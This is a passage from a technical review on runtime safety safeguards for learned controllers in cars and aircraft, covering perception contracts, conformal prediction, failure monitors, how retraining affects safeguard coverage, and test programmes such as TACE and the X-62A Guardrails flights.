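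The guarantee for the permitted conditions is weaker than it sounds, because the proof requires every output to conform and only 92.4% of the landing samples did. In the 30 simulated landings, 98.6% of about 30,000 outputs conformed, which still leaves an average of 14 non-conforming outputs per landing. The aircraft landed safely every time, presumably because a brief error hardly moves it, but this is a test result that does not follow from the proof. By the formula for failure-free runs, 30 safe landings show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about one in ten would fail.

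Showing much higher conformance would take much more data. To be 99.9% confident that no more than one output in a million breaks the contract, testers would need about 6.9 million samples, all of them conforming. The samples must also come from the conditions the aircraft will meet in service, and Li, Yang and colleagues list changes in those conditions as a limitation of their method.

### Using a contract while driving

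The true state is unknown while the car is driving, so the safeguard cannot look up which outputs the contract permits. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) therefore uses the contract in reverse. For each output, its system calculates the set of states that could have produced it and acts as if the riskiest of these were true. If a reading of 50 metres is possible when the obstacle is anywhere from 48 to 52 metres away, the car behaves as if it were 48 metres away. *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) uses a related method that maps each perceived value directly to its possible error.

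Miao and colleagues prove that this correction keeps the car safe if the perception system conforms to the contract. The proof also assumes that a command that is safe in one state is safe in any less risky state. They tested the method on a simulated car that followed another car and kept to its lane, using two existing networks, YOLOv8n for vehicles and LaneNet for lanes. The tests covered 54 scenarios, which combined three road layouts, six kinds of weather and three controllers.

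With perfect perception, the car was safe in all 54 scenarios. With the two networks, it was safe in the nine with clear weather and failed in the 45 with rain and fog. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and added an average of 2.8% to the driving time. In the remaining 12, the true state had at some point been outside the calculated set. A neural network had learned these sets from about 5,000 examples, and they contained the true state in only 91.2% of the test data.

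The theorem was therefore correct, but its premise was false in more than a quarter of the scenarios where the car needed it. The weather was deliberately extreme, and YOLOv8n is a small network, so these rates do not apply to commercial cars. However, they show that a learned contract can fail in the same weather as the perception system it is meant to correct.

Missed objects are difficult for this method too. Suppose the detector reports an empty road in fog. If the contract permits that output when a pedestrian is 20 metres away, the riskiest possible state includes a pedestrian at 20 metres, and the car has to brake on every empty road in fog. Avoiding this requires a contract that rules out missed pedestrians at close range, and someone has to show that the detector conforms to it.

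### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses past errors to bound the next one. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) surveys its use in autonomous systems.

An engineer collects K examples that played no part in training and gives each a score. For the car, the score could be the difference in metres between the measured and the true distance. The engineer also chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the bound fails, and calculates

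p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. The bound C is the p-th smallest of the K scores. If R is the score of a new example, then

P(R ≤ C) ≥ 1 − δ.

With 999 examples and δ = 1%, p is 990. If the 990th smallest error is 2 metres, the next error will be at most 2 metres with at least 99% probability. The proof uses only the ranking of the errors. The new error is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 99% chance of being among the lowest 990.

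This reasoning assumes that the old and new scores are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. It needs no further assumption about how the detector works or how its errors are distributed. Independent random draws from the same source are exchangeable. If the old scores were collected in summer and the new one comes from the first snowfall, the assumption fails because the new score is likely to be among the largest.

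The method can account for missed pedestrians if the engineer gives each one an infinite score. With 999 examples and δ = 1%, the bound is the 990th smallest score, which is infinite if the detector missed ten or more people. The safeguard then has no finite margin to use.

Guaranteeing a very low failure probability takes a lot of data here too. For δ = one in a million, the formula needs at least 999,999 examples, because with fewer, p exceeds K and no bound exists. Testing the whole car would take a similar number of failure-free runs, 3 million, although labelled images are cheaper than runs.

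The 99% is also an average over the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025), which applies the method to groups of safeguards, gives the distribution of the true coverage for a single set. With 999 examples and δ = 1%, that coverage is between 98.3% and 99.5% for 95% of sets.

The average over driving conditions matters more. If 1% of the examples come from unlit roads at night and the detector fails in all of them, the 99% statement can still be true even though the car is dangerous on every unlit road at night. The engineer can calibrate separately for night driving, but then has to do the same for rain, fog and low sun, and so again needs a grid of conditions with enough examples for each.

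Finally, the guarantee applies to one new example, while a car processes many images a second. At ten images a second, a 1% failure rate means one failure every ten seconds on average. Successive images are alike, so failures tend to come in runs, as the 12 frames of glare did. An engineer can instead use the largest error in a whole drive as the score. The guarantee then covers a whole drive, but collecting 999 examples requires 999 drives.

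### Monitors for unfamiliar inputs and violated assumptions

A monitor can also check during the drive whether the perception system is likely to be working. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes monitors by what they look for. Some check whether the system is inside its operational design domain, for instance whether it is raining too hard. Some look for inputs unlike the training data. Others try to predict whether the model will fail on the current input, familiar or not.

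A detector can handle an unfamiliar input correctly and still fail on a familiar one. For example, it may find a pedestrian in a carnival costume that appears nowhere in its training data, but miss one in a grey coat on an ordinary street. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs would then raise a false alarm about the costume and give no warning about the missed pedestrian.

Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, tested monitors on the detector YOLOv8 with 2,693 everyday photographs containing 10,777 people. Each monitor could reject photographs in which it predicted that the detector would miss someone. The researchers set each monitor to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone, then counted how many of the people in the accepted photographs the detector had found.

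| Monitor | People found in accepted photographs |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Three standard monitors for unfamiliar inputs | 65.1% to 65.5% |
| Zimmermann and colleagues' failure predictor | 84.5% |

The standard monitors made almost no difference. The failure predictor compares the detector's internal signals with those of DINO, a general-purpose vision model, and learns from labelled examples when a mismatch means the detector has missed someone. Even so, the detector missed 15.5% of the people in the photographs the failure predictor accepted. Many people in such photographs are small or partly hidden, so the figure would probably be lower for pedestrians directly in front of a car.

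The advantage also shrank on unfamiliar kinds of images. In rain, snow and fog, the detector found 71.4% of people in the images that the failure predictor accepted, compared with 67.3% to 68.3% for the three standard monitors. Across six kinds of unfamiliar images, including sketches and paintings, the average was 34.2%, compared with 32.8% for the best of those three. The lead on these images was only 1.4 percentage points, although the paper's abstract describes it as large.

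A 5% false alarm rate would be a problem in a car that processes ten images a second, because it would mean a false alarm about every two seconds. A car could wait for five alarms in a row before braking, but this would add half a second to the delay and raise the stopping distance from 47 to 61 metres.

*Taming Silent Failures* reports better results from a smaller test. In 100 challenging scenarios, the detector failed silently 31 times, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In 100 normal scenarios, it raised no false alarms. If the scenarios were a random sample, these counts would show with 95% confidence that the monitor misses at most about 19% of silent failures and raises a false alarm in at most 3% of normal scenarios. These rates are low enough to reduce accidents, but a guarantee would need far lower ones.

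A monitor might do better by following the detector over time. According to *TRIM*, existing monitors for lidar-based detectors judge one frame at a time, although failures often develop gradually, for instance as a parked car hides more and more of a pedestrian. The *TRIM* monitor tracks the detector's internal signals across frames. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes another approach, which compares several different perception models and looks for unfamiliar scenes. Its evaluation was qualitative and did not test the automatic switch to a backup, which would have to prevent an accident.

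A monitor can also estimate how likely the system is to stay safe. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (2025) does this from camera images and uses conformal prediction to bound the error of the estimate. The experiments used simulated cars and a balancing pole, partly because real driving data rarely contain safety violations. A developer calibrating such a monitor for a real car would face the same shortage of violations.

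Such estimates are useful only if they reach the rest of the system. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* recommends that a perception component accompany a label such as "pedestrian" with its evidence, its uncertainty and the conditions under which its output is reliable. When those conditions do not hold, it should report "unknown". The safeguard can then slow the car down instead of relying on an uncertain label.

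Bloomfield and Rushby describe a slower check, called a safety performance indicator. If a car is supposed to stay at least a metre from pedestrians, the developer can count how often it comes closer. Frequent violations by one car may mean its sensors are dirty, while frequent violations across the fleet suggest that a premise of the safety case is wrong. These counts can reveal a false premise that no test covered, but they cannot prevent the first accident.

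Every monitor adds the assumption that it will raise the alarm in time whenever the detector fails. Testers have to check this assumption in the same fog and glare that made the monitor necessary.

### Learned backup controllers, barrier functions and world models

The safeguard can also use learned components after the perception stage. A learned backup controller is the easiest case, because the safeguard can check each of the controller's plans before using it, as Black-Box Simplex does. The check still depends on correct information about the surroundings.

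A learned barrier function is a harder case because the proof requires a permitted command in every state of the safe set. Training can ensure this in the sampled states, but a neural network may behave differently between them. Miao and colleagues mention that Dawson and others learn a barrier function directly from sensor data such as lidar readings. This removes the separate detector and its contract, but requires evidence for the learned function itself.

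*A Physics-Informed Machine Learning Framework for Safe and Optimal Control* (2025) uses conformal prediction to check a learned safe set. The engineer samples N states from the set and counts the number k that turn out to be unsafe. The error rate for the set is then

(k + 1) / (N + 1).

If 999 sampled states are all safe, the error rate is one in a thousand.

That rate applies to a state picked at random from the set, but a car does not visit states at random. The original proof covered every primary controller because the recoverable set contained no unsafe states. If one state in a thousand is unsafe, a faulty controller may steer towards those states every time. The safeguard's measured success rate then depends on the primary controller, so testers can no longer ignore that controller.

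A learned world model also limits the guarantee. A safeguard needs to predict how things will move. Engineers can write down the physics of a braking car, but they have no such equations for a pedestrian deciding whether to cross, so a developer may train a model to predict what people do. A proof based on that model covers only the movements it predicts. The safeguard can instead assume that the pedestrian may move in any direction up to some maximum speed, which needs no learning but makes the car stop more often than necessary.

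### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes quantitative safety guarantees for AI systems in general. A guarantee would require a world model that describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification that states what must not happen, and a verifier that shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or an upper limit on the probability of a violation.

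The braking safeguard already has this structure. Its world model is the equations of motion, its specification is that the car does not hit the obstacle, and its verification is the proof. The proposal would extend the approach to systems whose effects are much harder to describe. The world model should include every future effect that matters for the specification and, where feasible, overestimate the range of possible outcomes, but it would not have to be complete.

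Bloomfield and Rushby consider such proposals "speculative" because they think engineers cannot yet understand learned components well enough to rule out faults in them.

This objection applies less to the proposal's verifier than to its world model. The verifier can check a system's outputs against the world model without any analysis of the network that produced them, just as the braking proof does not depend on the primary controller. In a car, though, learned perception supplies much of the world model's content, including where the people are. A verifier could prove that the car stops for every pedestrian in the model, but testers would still have to find out how often the model omits a pedestrian who is on the road.

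## Does the guarantee survive retraining of the controller?

Developers usually retrain a learned controller on new data and install the result repeatedly, perhaps every month. Haugh and colleagues warn that any change to a formally verified system may invalidate its proofs unless someone repeats the formal analysis. Retraining the primary controller does not invalidate a safeguard's proof if that proof assumes nothing about the controller. If the developer relies on measured coverage instead, the measurement applies only to the version of the controller that produced it.

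### Proofs that cover every controller

A proof based on the recoverable set holds for any primary controller, so a retrained version needs no new proof. Other safeguards use a model of the primary controller to predict what the controller would do over the next few seconds, and intervene only if they predict harm. They can intervene too late, and the developer has to replace the model every time the controller is updated.

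Using knowledge of the controller makes a safeguard less restrictive. Suppose the backup controller can only brake, while the primary controller reliably steers around obstacles that are too close for braking. A safeguard based on the recoverable set would stop the car from getting that close, but one that relies on the steering would allow it. Miller, Zeitler and colleagues (2023), in *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, used trial and error to train a switching rule of this less restrictive kind. In most of their simulated scenarios, it left the primary controller in charge for more time than existing methods did, often by more than 50%. The rule remained safe when they changed the vehicles' starting positions and speeds, but a new controller that steered less reliably could make it dangerous.

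Even a proof that covers every controller relies on assumptions that retraining can make false. The braking example assumed that the car accelerates at no more than 2 m/s². If the engine software enforces this limit, retraining cannot change it. But if 2 m/s² was only the highest acceleration observed with version 1, version 2 might accelerate at 4 m/s², and the car would need 51 metres to stop instead of 47. A larger network could also slow the safeguard down if both run on the same computer.

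If retraining changes a detector that the safeguard uses, testers have to measure the detector's errors again. They may have to do so even if the detector stays the same. For example, a retrained controller that drives closer to parked cars gives the camera a different view of the pedestrians between them. Conformal prediction assumes that the errors before and after retraining are exchangeable, which may no longer be true.

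### Why measured coverage does not carry over

Suppose version 1 of a controller causes 100 demands per million runs, and the safeguard stops 99 of them. Coverage is 99%, and one run in a million ends in harm. Version 2 causes only 20 demands per million runs, but the safeguard stops only 15 of them. Coverage drops to 75%, and five runs in a million end in harm, so the car with its safeguard is five times as dangerous even though the controller on its own is five times safer. A developer who still assumed 99% coverage would expect only 0.2 harms per million runs.

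This can happen without any change to the safeguard. Suppose the safeguard prevents every collision with a vehicle straight ahead, but only half of the collisions with cyclists coming from the side. Version 1 of the controller causes 98 demands of the first type and two of the second. Version 2 causes ten of each.

If training had only removed demands, harm could not have risen. Removing 80 of the demands with vehicles ahead would have lowered coverage to 95%, but harm would have stayed at one per million runs. Lower coverage therefore does not necessarily mean more harm. The danger comes from new mistakes that the safeguard cannot correct. Replaying version 1's demands will not reveal these mistakes, and waiting for them to occur takes longer as the controller improves.

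*Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and Delmas, 2022) proposes three measures that separate these effects. Safety gain is the benefit of the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the loss of performance. In the example, the safety gain falls from 99 to 15 harms per million runs, and the residual hazard rises from 1 to 5. A developer deciding whether to install version 2 should look at the residual hazard first.

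### Five versions of one controller

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (2022), Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli looked for this effect in a simulated car. They saved a neural network at five points during its training and paired each version with the same safeguard, a conventional program that brakes for obstacles detected by lidar. Each version drove in 2,400 scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four sets of random events.

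The researchers recorded each drive without the safeguard. They then replayed the same commands with the safeguard running, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before a crash. Otherwise, an early false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the dangerous situation. The table shows how the results changed from version 2 to version 5.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without safeguard | Coverage | Crashes per km with safeguard |
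|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, version 5 crashed less often than version 2 without the safeguard but more often with it. The increase with the safeguard is too small to mean much in normal traffic, but it is 18% with twice the vehicles. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the rate with the safeguard rose from 0.154 crashes per kilometre for version 2 to 0.174 for version 5. A developer who had reused version 2's coverage would have predicted 0.107 for version 5, which is 39% too low.

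Training improved the car overall from version 1, which had 0.228 crashes per kilometre with the safeguard in normal traffic. But version 3 was worse than version 2, both with and without the safeguard.

Even version 5 was a very poor driver, crashing about once every 3.4 kilometres on its own in normal traffic, and a commercial car's much rarer failures may change differently with training. The replay method also left out any crashes that the safeguard might cause, for instance by braking in front of another car. Terrosi and colleagues present their numbers as proof that the effect exists, not as an estimate of how common it is. They conclude that developers who rely on measured coverage must assess the controller and the safeguard together after every change, which takes much more work than assessing them separately.

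### Training with the safeguard switched on

Developers may leave the safeguard on during training so that a controller learning by trial and error does not wreck the machine. But the controller then never encounters the crashes its commands would have caused. A car's controller might learn to approach every junction at full speed because the safeguard always brakes in time.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022), Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues trained 880 controllers to find out how often such reliance develops. In one task, a spacecraft had to come within 20 metres of another at less than 0.2 metres per second. The safeguard enforced a speed limit that fell as the spacecraft got closer. The researchers trained ten controllers with each method and tested each one 100 times with the safeguard on and 100 times with it off. The table gives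 results for the two-dimensional version of the task, with one learning algorithm and a Simplex safeguard that simulates its backup manoeuvre.

| Training method | Success, safeguard on | Success, safeguard off | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard, no penalty | 73% | 27% | 191 |
| No safeguard, penalty for speeding | 91% | 93% | 0.6 |
| Safeguard, no penalty | 92% | 34% | 137 |
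| Safeguard, penalty for interventions | 73% | 46% | 108 |
| Safeguard, learning from its corrected commands | 2% | 0% | 456 |

Controllers trained with the safeguard and no penalty did much worse when it was off. Hamilton and colleagues interpret such a drop as learned dependence. But performance also dropped, from 73% to 27%, for controllers trained without a safeguard or a penalty, which cannot have learned to depend on a safeguard they never used in training. The drop therefore shows that a controller needs the safeguard, but not that training with it caused the need.

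The penalties made a larger difference. Controllers penalised for speeding did well without any safeguard. Penalising interventions helped less in this case but worked well in three dimensions, where success was 89% with the safeguard and 92% without it. The safeguard intervened only once in those 1,000 runs.

Success rates can hide a controller's need for the safeguard. Unpenalised controllers succeeded in 85% of two-dimensional runs with a Simplex safeguard that used a precomputed recoverable set, and in 83% with the safeguard turned off. But with it off, they broke the speed limits an average of 155 times per run.

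Controllers trained by the same method, with only the random numbers changed, also differed in how much they depended on the safeguard. A developer therefore cannot assume that repeating a training method will give the same result.

A proof that covers every controller remains valid however often the safeguard intervenes. But if the safeguard is imperfect, frequent interventions give it more chances to fail. Suppose each intervention independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing. With 137 interventions per run, about one run in eight would include a failure. With 0.6 per run, fewer than one run in a thousand would.

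Some designers want the controller to use the safeguard. *Learning When to Act* (2026) describes controllers that learn how long to wait between commands, so they communicate less often. When a simulated quadrotor's controller was trained without the safeguard and its penalty, the average interval fell from 0.281 to 0.222 seconds and the flight was less stable. In a separate pendulum experiment with a fixed interval, the safeguard intervened at 80.6% of steps, so a good result there would show little about the learned controller.

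### Retraining from interventions

Interventions can also serve as training data. In the original Simplex design, the primary controller stays off after a takeover until someone switches it back on. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) retrains the primary controller, a neural network, while the backup controller is in charge. The network keeps proposing commands, which the machine does not carry out, and a simulation calculates where each command would have led one step later. The network receives a large penalty if the machine would have left the recoverable set, and otherwise a reward based on performance.

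The network regains control when the machine is far enough inside the recoverable set, or when a simulation predicts that the retrained network would not trigger another takeover within a fixed number of steps. A wrong prediction may cause an extra handover but does not make the machine unsafe, because the safeguard still checks every command.

Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated rover that had to reach a target among 12 obstacles. In 10,000 runs, the safeguard took control 456 times, and the network received about 71,000 updates. The researchers tested the original and updated networks without the safeguard, from the same 1,000 starting positions. Runs with an unrecoverable command fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. Three million further samples of ordinary training helped less than these updates.

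Performance did not improve steadily. After 50,000 updates, only 43 runs had an unrecoverable command, but the number that ran out of time had risen from 35 to 50. The obstacles stood in the same places during training and testing, so these results are weak evidence about other surroundings.

In a second study, a deliberately undertrained network controlled the insulin supply of a simulated diabetes patient. The backup controller could only turn off the pump. The safeguard took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the next 9,600. By the formula for failure-free runs, the final network would need the safeguard in fewer than about one run in 3,200, with 95% confidence.

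Each of the rover's 71,000 updates produced a new controller, and nobody tested them all before they drove the rover. This is acceptable only because the proof covers every controller. Test coverage measured before the first update would have been out of date as soon as that update changed the controller.

The training signal also matters. In a pendulum experiment, Phan and colleagues trained some networks on the safe commands that the safeguard had substituted for their unsafe ones. These networks produced an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 test runs, usually within about 15 steps. Networks penalised for their unsafe commands produced none in 500 steps. Controllers that Hamilton and colleagues trained on corrected commands failed in a similar way, probably because a network trained only on corrections never learns which of its commands were bad.

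Training that penalises interventions does not penalise the network for dangers that an imperfect safeguard misses. In the two-version example, such training might remove all 99 demands that the safeguard stops and leave the one it misses. Harm would stay at one per million runs, but the safeguard's coverage would fall to zero. Terrosi and colleagues ask whether training on a safeguard's alarms makes the safeguard less effective, and leave the question to future research.

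### What to retest after an update

The safety tests needed after retraining depend on the basis of the safety claim. The table includes Littlewood and Rushby's approach, which assigns a probability to the claim that the safeguard is perfect.

| Basis of the claim | Valid after retraining? | Safety tests to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Proof for every primary controller | Yes, if its premises still hold | Any premise the update could affect, such as timing or detector error |
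| Probability that the safeguard is perfect | Yes, if the safeguard and its task are unchanged | The controller's failure rate |
| Coverage measured with one controller | No | The demand rate and coverage of the new version |
| Switching rule designed for one controller | No | The rule, after adapting it to the new version |

In every case, testers must also measure how often the safeguard intervenes. In the study by Terrosi and colleagues, false alarms rose from 0.4% to 0.8% between versions 1 and 5 of the controller, with the same safeguard and extra vehicles on the road. A lower intervention rate can mean that the controller has improved, or that it now makes mistakes the safeguard does not detect. Running the new version in simulation with the safeguard off helps testers tell which has happened.

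Handovers need new tests because the backup controller may leave the car in a position that was rare in the new version's training, such as standing still in the middle of a junction. Task performance also needs new tests because a safer controller may be slower or fail to finish the task. For a system that keeps learning in service, Haugh and colleagues call for regression tests at regular intervals and for models that predict how its behaviour will change.

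If the guarantee rests on a proof whose premises still hold, a monthly update might need only the 300 or so runs that check for needless stops, plus tests of handovers and the rest of the task. If it rests on measured coverage, each update needs another 7,400 tests, or 88,800 a year, according to the earlier calculation that split the safety target evenly. About half of the 7,400 are demands that testers have to create, and these must resemble the failures of a version that has not yet been on the road.

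## What have simulations, flight tests and systems in service shown?

A proof can show that a scenario needs no test, but how much testing this saves depends on how real safeguards perform. The simulations, flight programmes and accident statistics below provide some evidence, including computing times, limits kept and crashes avoided, but none includes a count of the tests that a safeguard made unnecessary. The closest figure is a 2022 estimate that one specially equipped aircraft brought forward the flight testing of AI pilots by at least a year.

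### Comparing switching rules in simulation

*RTAEval* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) presents a program for comparing safeguards. The user supplies a vehicle, its two controllers, the regions it must avoid and a switching rule. The program runs the scenario and records how long each decision takes, how close the vehicle comes to those regions, and how much of the time each controller is active.

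The table compares the average time per decision for two rules. One simulates a single future course and switches to the backup controller if that course enters a forbidden region. The other uses online reachability, which calculates a set containing every course the vehicle could take.

| Scenario | Vehicles | Single course | All possible courses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car following another car | 1 | 0.07 ms | 1.7 ms |
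| Car following another car | 5 | 0.16 ms | 6.0 ms |
| Aircraft avoiding a building | 1 | 5.0 ms | 37 ms |
| Aircraft avoiding a building | 3 | 12 ms | 59 ms |
| Aircraft avoiding a building | 10 | 50 ms | 114 ms |
| Aircraft avoiding the ground | 1 | 6.1 ms | 48 ms |

The simulation ran in 50-millisecond steps. With three or more aircraft near the building, online reachability took longer than one step, so an aircraft that had to decide at every step could not have used it on that computer. A slow rule also adds to the delay the safeguard must allow for. In the braking example, an extra 114 milliseconds would raise the stopping distance from 47 to about 50 metres.

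The faster rule gives weaker assurance. In the car-following example, it checks only whether the predicted course leads to a collision, not whether the backup controller could still prevent one at the next decision. The table therefore shows roughly how much computing time the stronger method needs, although faster code than this Python program would reduce that time.

Simulations can also make a safeguard look better than it is by moving the vehicle with the same model that the safeguard uses for its predictions, as in the Black-Box Simplex study of F-16s. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a more demanding test, in which the safeguard used a simple model of flight while the simulated aircraft followed a detailed model based on flight data, including time delays. The primary controller was a neural network that had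 learned to hold a given altitude, heading and speed. Such a test can reveal errors in the safeguard's simple model, but only a flight can reveal the errors in the detailed model.

### A watchdog for small drones

Test range managers are reluctant to let an aircraft fly if nobody can predict its behavior. The Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins University developed a safeguard called TACE for such flights. *Safe Testing of Autonomous Systems Performance* (Scheidt, Lutz and colleagues, 2015) describes its main part, a "watchdog" program on board the drone. Before a flight, the test staff enter the limits and the response to each violation. If the drone breaks a limit, the watchdog cuts off the software under test and sends its own commands to the autopilot. It can do this without a radio link, and it treats a lost link as a fault that requires a response.

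TACE also feeds the drone sensor data about simulated aircraft and vehicles. The drone can then react to heavy air traffic while flying in a nearly empty sky, and a collision with a simulated aircraft does no damage.

The first flights took place at the US Army's Aberdeen test range. The team designed scenarios to provoke the software into breaking the limits. *Taming the Terminator* (Lutz, D'Amico and colleagues, 2018) reports ten further scenarios at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with small hand-launched Lynx drones. These covered four kinds of limit: distance from other aircraft, loss of the radio link, the boundaries of the range, and the drone's own limits, such as its maximum bank angle.

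In one scenario, two drones searched for a simulated ground vehicle. The drone that found it sent the position to the other, which flew there and came too close to the first. The watchdogs stopped the search and sent the drones to separate waiting points. Each watchdog had its own processor, so a fault in the software under test could not disable it.

After an intervention, the test director can resume the scenario, change it slightly or move to the next one. The team therefore gets more tests out of each flight and can try software that the range would otherwise not allow to fly. This makes testing faster and safer, but it does not reduce the number of scenarios to test.

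Scheidt and colleagues claim that TACE provides "guaranteed safe testing", but they report no success rate, and the formal tools meant to support the claim were still under development. Ten scenarios are also too few for a strong statistical claim. Even if the watchdog responded correctly in all ten, and they were a random sample, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that it fails in fewer than about 26% of such scenarios.

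Lowman and Van Besien (2017) report in *Exploring Novel Approaches to the TACE Watchdog* that a fault in the watchdog's logic left the simulated aircraft adrift in early testing. The watchdog had entered a condition for which it had no active state. Engineers may also have to reconfigure the watchdog for each test range, because each range can have its own limits and responses. Lowman and Van Besien expected occasional errors in these configurations and proposed checking each one with a program that looks for a proof, such as a proof that the watchdog always has an active state. Under this proposal, the developer would need a new proof for every configuration, even if the software under test stayed the same.

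They also simulated one aircraft chasing another, which had to keep its distance from the pursuer and stay inside the range. Near the edge, both aircraft repeatedly crossed the boundary and came back. A watchdog that can enforce each limit separately may still fail when two limits conflict, so testers have to include such combinations.

The laboratory has since adapted TACE for wider use. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *Runtime Safety Assurance for AFWERX Autonomy Prime*, TACE will serve as the watchdog for a US Air Force programme that tries out new autonomy software at low cost.

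### Learned pilots in a modified F-16

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force modified so experimental software can fly it. Edwards AFB's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 test flights in December 2022 in which AI agents flew the X-62A. Some agents practised dogfights and others longer-range combat, all against simulated opponents.

Engineers could replace one agent with another in minutes, and could update an agent with data from a flight and fly it again within hours. An official credited this speed to the aircraft's "safety trip" system, which disengages the experimental software when the aircraft exceeds set limits. Ryan Hefron, who managed one of the two programmes for the research agency DARPA, gave the estimate of at least a year saved. He attributed the saving to a recent upgrade that made new software quicker to install and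 safer to test. His estimate therefore includes time saved by faster installation as well as by the safeguard, and it doesn't show whether the number of tests fell.

The agents later flew against real F-16s with pilots on board. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports 21 test flights and more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software in less than a year. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, a speed at which an aircraft covers that distance in just over a second.

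Safety pilots on board could switch the AI off, but they never had to during the dogfights. This is encouraging evidence about the agents, but it doesn't show how well the pilots would have performed as a backup. Kohler doesn't say how often the automatic safety trips disengaged an agent, so nobody can calculate the trips' coverage from his account.

The programme has continued into 2026. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a real jet in eight flights, using data from an infrared sensor. This is the company's own account of agents it built. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* says that tests in April 2026 included improved safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by the user, but it gives no results for these rules.

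### A pilot who tried to break the limits

The X-62A carried a safeguard called Guardrails on five flights in September 2024. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first safeguard based on control barrier functions to fly on a full-scale fixed-wing aircraft.

Its backup manoeuvre is a level turn through 180 degrees. Guardrails repeatedly simulates this turn from the aircraft's current state and calculates the smallest margin, h, that would remain to any limit. It then mixes the pilot's command with the backup command:

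command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh).

When the margin is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has almost full control. At zero margin, λ is one and the backup controller has full control. The constant β determines how early the backup controller gains influence. With β = 0.01 per foot, for example, the backup would have a 37% share at a margin of 100 feet and a 90% share at 10 feet.

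Jäger and colleagues warned that such blends are difficult to prove safe. Singletary and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the backup controller full control at the edge of the recoverable set. By their theorem, the aircraft can then never leave the set, whatever the pilot does, as long as the model of the aircraft is correct.

The flights included 14 test points in which a human pilot tried to break the limits. Guardrails kept the aircraft between a floor of 18,700 feet and a ceiling of 22,700 feet. When the pilot rolled towards a forbidden area for about 25 seconds, Guardrails held the aircraft parallel to the boundary. In the longest test, the pilot repeatedly tried to break several limits for ten minutes but never crossed the boundary or the floor.

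The aircraft exceeded its g-force limit by less than 1 g. The safeguard had capped the commanded force at 4 g. In the model, this cap is enough to enforce the limit because the actual force approaches the commanded force without ever passing it. The real aircraft overshot because its controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. The team counted every test point as a success and suggested fixing the overshoot with a wider margin or a better model.

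The model also treats the aircraft as a single point and leaves out wind and changes in airspeed. In some tests, the aircraft lost speed rapidly, which Guardrails was not designed to prevent. The team proposes adding limits on the aircraft's pitch and its angle to the airflow.

The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot pushed against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened earlier than necessary near the floor. Giving the backup controller more influence would reduce the bobbing but leave the pilot with less control.

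By the formula for failure-free runs, 14 passes show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 19%. But a hostile pilot tests a safeguard much harder than an ordinary pilot does, and the theorem covers every pilot. A team that replaced the human with an AI agent would therefore have little reason to repeat these 14 tests, as long as the agent stayed within the conditions where the model is accurate. The flights did not include an AI agent, so they do not show how often one would trigger the safeguard.

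### An aircraft that learned to taxi

A backup controller is easier to design for an aircraft on the ground because the aircraft can stop. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes a safeguard that Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, developed for taxiing. A neural network uses camera images to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line, and the steering follows this estimate.

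The safeguard makes its own estimates with conventional methods. One uses satellite navigation, another finds the centre line with image processing, and a third adds up the accelerations measured by inertial sensors. The safeguard uses the estimate with the highest confidence. The image processing could fail in the same glare as the network, but the other two methods do not use the camera.

If the aircraft seems likely to leave the runway, the safeguard orders it to slow down or stop. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to recover. This avoids some needless stops, which would make the aircraft a hazard to others on the runway. The developers used formal specifications to generate the parts that choose an estimate and issue the order, together with a proof that these parts meet the specifications.

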